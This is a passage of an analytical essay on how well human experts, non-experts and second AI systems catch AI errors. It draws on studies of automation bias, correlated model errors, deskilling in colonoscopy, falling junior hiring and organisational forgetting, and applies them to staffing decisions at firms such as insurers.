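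The number of escaped errors also depends on how much the firm produces, and AI makes it easier to produce more. If output doubles from 10,000 to 20,000, the error rate has to fall to 0.375% to keep escaped errors at 60.

The calculation gives all errors equal weight, so it probably overstates how well the remaining staff can check the AI's work. They may catch misspelt names and wrong dates but miss a misread policy clause that denies a customer the payout for a house repair.

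### Whether better AI can make up for the loss

The best reply is Dorsey's point that AI is improving quickly. The error rate will not stay at 2%, and if it falls fast enough, the improvement can more than make up for weaker review.

There is good evidence of rapid improvement. METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

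In the example, the reply holds only if the error rate falls by nearly two thirds on the firm's own work. Faster progress on well-defined tasks makes that more likely but doesn't establish it. In Hong's test, even the two models that top Epoch AI's own capabilities index fell short of its standard for employees. Xu and colleagues also cite 2024 research, on models that are now old, in which more capable models made at least as many errors as weaker ones on some kinds of task.

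If the error rate halved every year, it would take about 17 months to fall from 2% to 0.75%. In that time, a firm with 10,000 outputs a month would let through roughly 700 more errors than if it had stayed at 60 a month. If the errors were in burst-pipe claims, the firm could compensate the customers and probably still save money overall, but if they affected urgent operations, some of the harm would be permanent.

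Better software would also have improved the experts' results. At an error rate of 0.75%, they would have missed only 22 or 23 errors, compared with 60 for the remaining staff. As the AI improves, the ratio between the two groups' missed errors stays the same, but the difference shrinks. If the software made just one error in 10,000 outputs, weaker review would miss only about one extra error in every 20,000 outputs. Paying experts to read everything would then be hard to justify for most tasks. The reply is therefore right about where rapid improvement could lead, and the dispute is about whether a particular firm's software is already that accurate.

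A firm without experts may be unable to tell how many of the AI's errors its staff miss. Suppose staff log 15 errors in 10,000 outputs. The AI's error rate may be 0.75%, with staff catching a fifth of the errors and missing 60. Or the error rate may be 1.5%, with staff catching only a tenth and missing 135. The log would be the same in both cases, so someone who can recognise the errors has to recheck a sample to find out which is true.

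*AI's Double-Edged Sword*, from the research and advisory company Gartner, uses the term "AI lock-in" for what happens when employees stop practising basic tasks and rely so heavily on AI that they can no longer question, correct or replace its output. Gartner predicts that by 2030 half of enterprises will have "irreversible" shortages of skilled people in two or more critical roles.

The forecast comes from Gartner, a consultancy that sells advice to companies with this sort of problem, and the article gives no data or method for the figure. It lists declining accuracy of generative AI as one of the causes, along with unchecked automation and low wages, although most recent evidence suggests that AI is getting better. "Irreversible" also seems too strong. Gartner says senior posts in software, recruiting and law often take 12 to 18 months to fill, which is a long time to run a critical task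 without a competent reviewer but does not make the loss permanent.

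## Who can catch AI errors: experts, non-experts and other AI systems

To judge what it loses when its experts leave, a firm needs to know how many more errors they catch than the people or AI systems that would check the work instead. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this on ordinary office work in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company a task from a real hiring test for data scientists, which was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Five of the participants were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. Each had 30 minutes and the same AI agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

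The data did not record who had left, as the written instructions stated, so participants had to define a substitute. Without human guidance, the agent defined a circular one. For example, it might label people as leavers because their working hours had fallen, then use those hours to "predict" that they would leave. This mistake, which data scientists call label leakage, produces a model that appears more than 90% accurate but gives no information about who leaves.

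The researchers graded each finished document for completeness and validity, and asked participants what they had built and how it worked. Based on self-reported data-science experience, they classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices. The novices' work was 14.6% more complete on average. The experts' work was slightly more valid, at 59% against 50%, and they understood much more of what they had made, scoring 51% against 22%. But three experts scored zero for understanding. One of them had handed the job to three subagents and ran out of time before reading the result.

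Fifteen participants managed to train a model, and 11 of those models contained label leakage that their builders didn't notice. This happened to four of the six experts who trained a model and seven of the nine novices, but the group is too small for that difference to mean much. Only two people in the study noticed the problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were experienced data scientists. Expertise may therefore have been necessary to see this error, but most of the experts missed it too.

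Participants also reviewed a flawed plan and a flawed analysis without AI. Mistakes visible in the text were fairly easy to find. For instance, 70% objected that the analysis left out people who did not use the tool it was about. But nobody noticed that the analysis reported correlations of about −0.005, which is practically zero, and then explained what a negative correlation would mean. Reviewers could catch this only by comparing the conclusion with the numbers, as a claims handler compares an invoice with the photographs.

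A manager could not have identified the good reviewers by asking them. Participants who trusted AI more were much more confident in their results, but their results were no better than other people's. Seven of the twelve novices were also less involved in the work than they had said they would be.

Ma and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. Their participants were also building something against the clock, whereas a reviewer in an office usually gets a finished piece of work. (Applicants who took the original hiring test had several days.)

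### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical experiments measure detection more precisely, because the researchers know the right answer and can control what the AI tells the doctor. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. An AI system supposedly suggested a score for each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

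| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the software's suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference, so an employer who compared the three groups only on those cases would have seen no reason to pay for the most experienced. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the correct rating, but they still got more than half wrong. At these rates, the very experienced group would miss about 109 of the 200 wrong outputs in the previous section's example, and the inexperienced group would miss about 160.

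The AI was simulated, so its mistakes may not resemble those of real software. Diagnostic Imaging also notes that the researchers did not compare these results with those of radiologists reading without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate with or without AI.

A smaller experiment does have that comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

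Experience may protect people better against an AI's false alarms than against its omissions. An expert can check the spot marked by a false alarm and see that it is a normal blood vessel, but when the AI reports nothing, she has no particular spot to check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was none. They also looked less often and more briefly at those cases. An insurer faces a similar danger if its software flags some claims as doubtful and handlers stop reading the rest.

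Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may be harder to resist than a score. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

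The average probably understates the harm, because it includes three cases in which both groups had the same advice. If the errors affected only the other three, they lowered scores by about 28 points on each. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

This trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none. However, a review by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice. The review also reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer to AI more when an answer is difficult to check.

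### Whether explanations help

Reviewers might catch more errors if they could see how the AI reached its answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, with 101 American radiologists and 20 published cases. One group worked without AI advice. The others received GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

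Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The other two formats brought smaller gains that could have been due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists tell good advice from bad.

The study's figures only partly support that conclusion. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed it 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation (25% to 31%). Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses adopted a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time, perhaps because five options look like a complete set. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%). The advantage of seeing the reasoning remained after one statistical adjustment for this difference, but disappeared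 when the researchers compared only cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians saw a model's answer before its reasoning, and the reasoning did not reduce the harm from misleading answers. The order seems to matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI's recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. Physicians otherwise tended to use an explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt it as their own. An insurance handler who opens a file and finds a settlement already drafted is in the worse position of seeing the recommendation first.

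### Planted errors in EduPanel

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) avoided this problem in *EduPanel* by having reviewers judge first. EduPanel is an AI system, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos on their own, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and could revise their ratings. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the reviewers that the AI could be wrong, but did not mention the planted errors.

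The reviewers rejected 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers counted as valid, and 10% of the AI's correct scores. Larger errors were easier to catch, but reviewers rejected even scores that were off by four points only 55% of the time. The researchers had left out any error that required outside knowledge of the subject to catch, which is where expertise should matter most.

Reviewers rarely changed their own ratings, doing so 17% of the time when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong. In this design, they already had an independent rating, and keeping it stopped most of the planted errors from doing harm, including many they had not recognised. But they also missed useful corrections. In an office where the AI's draft takes effect unless somebody changes it, the same reluctance to make changes would let the errors through.

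### AI systems as reviewers

One of those corrections concerned a biology video whose narrator said that DNA is copied in the first phase of cell division, although it is copied before division begins. EduPanel flagged the mistake. All 12 human reviewers had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they did not know enough biology to judge it. Dong and colleagues found up to 16 cases in which the AI may have noticed something the group had missed, though some may just be differences of opinion.

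AI has also exposed mistakes in the official answers to physics tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined AI answers marked wrong on six physics benchmarks. Flaws in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the error cases they audited, and in many cases the AI's solution was correct and the official one was not. The experts found such flaws in all six benchmarks.

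In the physics benchmarks, the AI solved the problem independently rather than reviewing anyone's work. When its answer differed from the official one, a physicist worked out which was correct. A firm could copy this by having a second system settle each claim from the original documents, without seeing the first system's draft, and sending any disagreements to someone who can resolve them. The firm would still need that person, but for far fewer files.

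Asking an AI to check its own work is easier but seems less effective. Two novices in the study by Ma and colleagues did this, and both ended up with complete documents but undetected label leakage. The researchers used a different model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to help grade the results. Human graders corrected only 15 of its 160 scores, but mostly because it had overlooked the same leakage, which was the error that mattered most.

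*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that GPT-5's answers to structured questions about 24 cancer research papers were statistically indistinguishable from those of specialists. But the models tested had a similar weakness. They were least reliable at judging a paper's methods and spotting contradictions within it, which are large parts of a reviewer's job. These were 2025 models, and the researchers could not directly compare their error rate on those tasks with the experts'.

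A second AI system is most useful for catching errors if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tests for this by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. On a question with three wrong options, two models that erred at random would agree a third of the time. The paper finds that models' errors are correlated, especially if the models come from the same developer or are individually accurate. Firms would naturally choose two of the most accurate models, whose errors are more likely to overlap. Some of this overlap may be harmless, since accurate models may both choose a wrong answer that is nearly right.

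*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examines pairs drawn from 15 openly available models as they judged the same claims. On average, both models wrongly accepted 13.3% of the false claims, and their errors had a correlation of 0.25. Suppose that two reviewers each miss a share *m* of errors, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. Then:

share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

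If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.25, 8% get past both. The second reviewer still catches more than half of what the first one missed, but twice as many errors escape as a manager would expect from multiplying the two miss rates. If the second reviewer were an exact copy of the first, with a correlation of 1, it would catch nothing new.

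Buying the second system from another company does not guarantee independence. When Dong and colleagues replaced Gemini with a GPT model, EduPanel became much less lenient towards visual material, but both versions scored factual accuracy too generously. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with an AI judge built specifically to make decisions. It finds that the language models repeated nearly all of that judge's confident errors, so passing work from one to the other improved the results only slightly. The paper acknowledges that some of these "errors" may reflect disagreement among the human raters who supplied the reference answers, a possibility worth taking seriously after what happened with the physics benchmarks. When two AI systems agree with each other but not with a person, their agreement alone does not show whether they share a mistake or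 the person has made one.

One trial suggests that even imperfect AI reviewers can make people more careful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, repeated the faulty-advice experiment with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three models of different families. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw the advice alone, though the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

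### When adding a person lowers accuracy

Human reviewers can miss an AI system's errors, and they can also replace its right answers with wrong ones. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to diagnose written cases with or without access to GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians scored 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists.

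The trade magazine Medical Economics reports the same pattern in wider research. Where AI alone outperformed people, adding a person to check its work significantly reduced accuracy. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone. One likely reason is that people distrust algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate, and this distrust is strongest among highly trained experts. An expert's confidence can therefore lead her to reject good advice as well as bad.

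Simple arithmetic shows when a reviewer does more harm than good. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *h* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *f* of the right ones. She improves the results only if:

h × d > (1 − h) × f

EduPanel's reviewers rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. If a reviewer with those rates fixed every error she rejected but replaced every correct answer she rejected with a wrong one, she would improve the results only if the AI was wrong more than 18.5% of the time. With 10,000 outputs and a 2% error rate, she would correct 88 errors and introduce 980. To improve the results at that error rate, she would have to reject fewer than about 0.9% of the correct answers.

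This is the strongest argument for removing human reviewers, and it gets stronger as AI improves. But it assumes that a reviewer's doubt immediately changes the outcome. If she has to reopen the file and find evidence before changing anything, most false alarms take up her time but don't change the answer. For example, a claims handler who suspects an invoice can look at the photographs again.

The studies in which AI did better alone also relied mostly on written or published cases that researchers had selected and that had known answers. In routine work, people can collaborate with AI successfully. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, in which radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two human readers. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI support. The trial had no group in which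 AI worked alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists contributed.

### The experiment that would settle the matter

Researchers plant errors because natural ones are rare and expensive to identify, but this changes the task. In the main part of the experiments with planted errors, between a quarter and a half of the AI's outputs were wrong. An office reviewer may see an error in only one file in 50, or even less often, and people watch less carefully when almost nothing goes wrong, as Bainbridge pointed out. Volunteers also know that researchers are studying them. Both differences suggest that office reviewers catch fewer errors than the experiments indicate. However, an office reviewer can phone the customer or ask a colleague, which most participants could not do.

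A better experiment would use a firm's real files and the AI's own mistakes. An insurer could take several thousand settlements drafted by its software and send copies to four kinds of reviewer: experienced handlers, recent recruits, a second AI system, and experienced handlers who could see the second system's objections. The human reviewers would receive the files in their normal queue, with the usual deadlines and nothing to mark them as a test. A fifth set of results, with no review, would show whether each kind of reviewer improved on the software. A panel of specialists would also settle every file from the original documents, without seeing the software's draft.

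The insurer would then count the errors each kind of reviewer caught, the correct settlements they wrongly changed and the time they took. It would also have to record how serious each error was and which errors several reviewers missed. A second AI system that caught 60% of errors could be a good replacement for handlers who caught the same share, unless it missed the expensive ones.

Such trials are scarce because they take so much of specialists' time. By a conventional calculation, a trial needs about 93 errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between reviewers who catch 70% of errors and reviewers who catch 50%. At an error rate of 2%, each group would have to review about 4,650 settlements. If every group reviewed the same files, the panel would have to settle 4,650 claims from scratch. At half an hour each, that would take more than 2,300 hours, or well over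 a year's work for one specialist.

The trial is easier to justify for a critical task than for burst-pipe claims. In either case, the insurer would need to run it before cutting staff, while there were still enough experienced employees to review the files and sit on the panel.

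## Whether skills fade and too few new experts are trained

An insurer that keeps its experienced handlers could still lose much of what they know. The handlers may get worse at work they now leave to software. They may have no equally skilled successors, because software does the tasks people used to learn on or because the insurer has stopped recruiting. The office may also lose the ability to do the work as people who understood different parts of it leave and old routines lapse. A refresher course cannot restore a skill that a junior never learned, such as judging an invoice, although critics tend to call all of these problems deskilling.

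### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most discussed evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to develop fewer cancers later.

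In late 2021 four Polish centres installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before installation and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before the software arrived (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, and rates fell at all four centres.

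With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Their own skill may have dropped so far that the software only partly made up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

A change in the patients may explain the lower detection rate. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and people over 60 were more than twice as likely to have an adenoma detected. More of the later patients were men, however, which should have pushed the rate up. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*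 that the extra work may have tired the doctors. Screening had stopped at the same time, though, so their total workload may not have risen nearly as much. The change in patients seems the more serious problem, especially as the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that 19 doctors are too few to generalise from, and that the study lacks withdrawal times, the time each doctor spent inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back. Doctors at any skill level find less when they hurry this inspection.

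Critics also point to the secondary outcomes, which did not decline significantly. Margondai and colleagues consider this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is weaker for the average number of adenomas per examination, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is a drop of about a fifth, the same proportion as in the main result, but it was not significant because the measure is noisier. However, the number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, barely changed (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), and the doctors found eight cancers afterwards compared with six before. If the doctors did get worse, it was probably at finding the less dangerous growths.

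Budzyń and two co-authors have become more cautious. The Hospitalist earlier quoted the researchers as saying that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". In their reply to letters in the journal, they called the work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real. They did not address the differences between patients or the steady count of advanced adenomas.

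In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the result but dispute its meaning. They describe "skill reallocation", in which people practise part of a task less once a tool reliably does it, and turn their attention to other parts. For example, a doctor who stops scanning every frame for growths may spend more time exposing hidden folds of the bowel. In their view, the loss becomes dangerous only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it would need without the software. The study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else.

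Three months is also a very short time for someone with 27 years' experience to lose a skill. Osmani asks whether the doctors had instead changed their habits. An earlier experiment found that people's eyes move less across the screen when detection software is running, and a doctor used to waiting for the software's marker may keep looking less carefully when it is off. The result for the patient is the same either way, but a habit should be much quicker to reverse than the loss of a skill.

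### Attempts to find the effect again

Two later studies did not find this effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The figures are the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

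| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last periods. But the estimate for the experienced doctors is consistent with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp.

The trial contradicts the Polish result less directly than it appears to. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them without it, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone, which fits the idea of a habit. The software also did not improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate, so they may never have come to rely on it. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, which may account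 for much of the Polish doctors' decline in detection.

A Japanese study is closer in design, because its doctors also alternated between rooms with and without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 examinations at one centre over three years. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the other doctors' rates stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues point out that ordinary learning over three years could have hidden some loss of skill, but a fall as large as the one in the Polish study should still have been noticeable.

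*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, reports that doctors found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate without AI as with it. The letter suggests that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients could explain the gap. If the letter's explanation is right, the harm occurs while the AI is running and has little to do with fading skill, but a steady detection rate can still hide a change in what doctors are finding.

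A short-term drop in attention seems plausible among people who switch between working with and without AI, but a lasting loss of skill in experienced doctors remains unproven. Sánchez rates the Polish finding as a "signal", the second of four grades, but the review counted that finding as the only direct evidence and so gave no weight to the Norwegian or Japanese results.

Research on whether older tools weaken skills is mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 aviation study in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. A claims reviewer's work is more like these mental tasks than like flying by hand. People who habitually use satellite navigation have worse spatial memory, and theirs declined faster over three years. But reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies found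 that calculators improved students' mathematical skills, and a review of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults linked technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment, although healthier people may also be more likely to use technology. Generative AI could have a different effect because it takes over reasoning and writing as well as arithmetic, but so far this has been argued more than tested.

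### Why confidence is a poor measure of skill

Several studies ask people about their skills instead of testing them. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Participants also worked on four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation with constraints. Those who used ChatGPT rated whether the answer was right and whether they could prove it, and they were less confident of proving it on the harder problems. On the hardest, 47.8% of answers were correct, but the share of participants who believed theirs was correct was 34.6 points higher.

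Accuracy was 95.2% on the easiest problem and 47.8% on the hardest, so these figures don't measure a decline over the six months of surveys. People joined and dropped out between surveys, and there was no comparison group without AI. The paper warns against causal conclusions.

Even a perfect survey of confidence would be an unreliable measure of skill loss. Someone who has caught ChatGPT in a few mistakes may feel less able to verify its answers despite having become better at it. Fading skill may also leave a person's confidence unchanged, since noticing the loss takes some of the same skill. An insurer that asked its claims handlers every year whether they could still settle a claim by hand could get reassuring answers for a decade while their ability declined.

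Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters for *Resume-ing Control* and found that AI was eroding both their expertise and their judgement about when to use it, especially among junior recruiters. The same caution applies to this finding, because nobody tested the recruiters and the interviewers had asked about deskilling directly. But the interviews do show how deskilling might happen. The AI wrote the job requirements and interview questions and summarised the candidates' answers, so recruiters who believed they had the final say were choosing from material they had not prepared.

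### The fall in junior hiring

Junior staff learn by doing the job, but two large American studies suggest that firms are now offering fewer junior jobs where AI can do much of the work.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used monthly records from ADP, a large payroll company, to compare workers of different ages in occupations with more and less exposure to AI. They controlled for anything that affected a whole firm at once. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13% in relative terms after late 2022, while senior employment in the same occupations held steady or grew. A revision in November 2025 raised the estimate to 16%. The fall was much smaller where AI mostly helps people with their work than where it mostly does the work for them.

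Hosseini and Lichtinger, in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), used résumés and job advertisements to study individual firms. They counted a firm as an adopter of generative AI if it had advertised for someone to integrate the technology into its business. According to Xu and colleagues, junior employment at these firms fell by roughly 9% to 10% within six quarters, while senior employment barely changed. As in the New York Fed's survey, most of the fall came from reduced hiring rather than from people leaving.

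American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Juniors usually suffer first when hiring slows, so these changes could explain some of the decline. The decline also starts around the release of ChatGPT, before many firms could have reorganised their work around it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly address these problems by comparing occupations within the same firm, and their result holds when they leave out technology companies. This would not fully rule out a shock that hit particular kinds of work, such as programming, in every firm. Hosseini and Lichtinger's study is instead vulnerable to differences between firms, because a firm that advertises for an AI specialist may already have decided to change its staffing for other reasons. The two studies have different weaknesses but reach similar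 results, so AI probably explains some of the decline, though nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

To see how a fall of this size could affect the supply of experts, suppose an insurer needs ten experienced handlers, each of whom serves for 20 years after five years of training. One retires every two years, so if half of all recruits leave before they finish training, the insurer has to recruit one person a year. Cutting recruitment by 10% would eventually leave it with nine experienced handlers instead of ten. It could probably manage with nine, particularly if the software had reduced the work.

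If the insurer instead freezes hiring completely for five years, it will notice nothing at first, because earlier recruits will still be finishing their training. Over the following five years, no new experts will replace the handlers who retire, so the group will shrink from ten to seven or eight. Even if the insurer doubles its usual hiring as soon as the freeze ends, it will gain no extra experts until that second period is over. The averages in the employment studies could therefore combine firms that have a serious problem with firms that have none.

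### Learning with AI

Juniors who do get hired may learn less if AI does the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an Anthropic experiment, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two short tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had written the code by hand, and the gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

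Scores differed greatly depending on how participants used the assistant. Those who handed the task over, or kept asking the AI to fix their errors, generally scored below 40%. Those who asked it to explain the ideas, or who had it write code and then questioned it until they understood, scored 65% or more. Participants chose their own approach, so the keener learners may simply have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the task, so the experiment cannot show whether the gap would persist after months on the job. Still, finding faults is the skill a reviewer needs most, and people normally learn it by making mistakes and fixing them.

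The strongest evidence in the other direction comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 agents at a software company as it gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained far more. During outages of the assistant, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced, which suggests they had learned from it. Agents who had used it longer kept more of the gain, as did those who had followed its suggestions closely.

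The agents seem to have learned better ways of dealing with customers by seeing good suggestions hundreds of times. If the AI had merely been doing the job for them, their performance should have dropped back to its old level during outages. It probably helped that they had to decide whether to use each suggestion and could see from the customer's reaction within minutes whether it had worked. A junior claims handler who approves a drafted settlement may never find out that it was wrong. Working quickly during an outage also doesn't show that agents can recognise bad advice, which the study did not test. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their work slipped slightly.

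Medical training also gives the optimists some support. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, followed six doctors and found that those who had trained with detection software later performed better colonoscopies. With only six doctors, one or two talented trainees could account for the result. In Norway, inexperienced doctors lost part of their improvement when they worked without the software again. After adjustment, no clear improvement remained, but they did not end up worse than they had started.

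On this evidence, AI appears to help juniors learn when they must still make decisions and soon see the consequences, and to hinder them when they can finish a task without understanding it. This makes it hard to say in general that AI stops people learning. A firm that wants reviewers in ten years has some control over which kind of work it gives its recruits.

### How organisations forget

An organisation can lose an ability even if none of its people becomes less skilled. The best-known measurement of this is in C. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), which studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner, between 1970 and 1984. Aircraft makers normally need less labour for each successive plane, because their workers find better ways to build it. Lockheed followed this pattern for the first few years. Then orders collapsed, the company cut production,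 and the labour needed for each plane rose again.

The traditional explanation of the learning curve has no room for this, since it treats experience as the total number of planes a company has ever built, which cannot fall. Benkard let experience fade:

experience this month = δ × experience last month + planes built last month

Benkard estimated δ, the share of experience a company keeps from one month to the next, at about 0.96. Lockheed therefore lost roughly 4% of its experience each month, and only about 61% remained after a year. Part of the later rise in labour came from a new version of the plane, to which the old experience applied only partly, but forgetting remained important when Benkard allowed for that. Turnover is a likely cause of the forgetting, because workers whom Lockheed laid off took their knowledge of the plane with them.

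Under the equation, a company that builds planes at a steady rate gains experience until each month's new planes just replace what it forgets. With δ at 0.96, that happens when its experience reaches 25 times its monthly output. At three planes a month, its experience levels off at 75 planes, even if it has built hundreds. If it cuts production to one a month, its experience falls towards 25. The industry's old rule of thumb is that doubling experience saves a fifth of the labour, so at 25 each plane would take about 42% more work than at 75.

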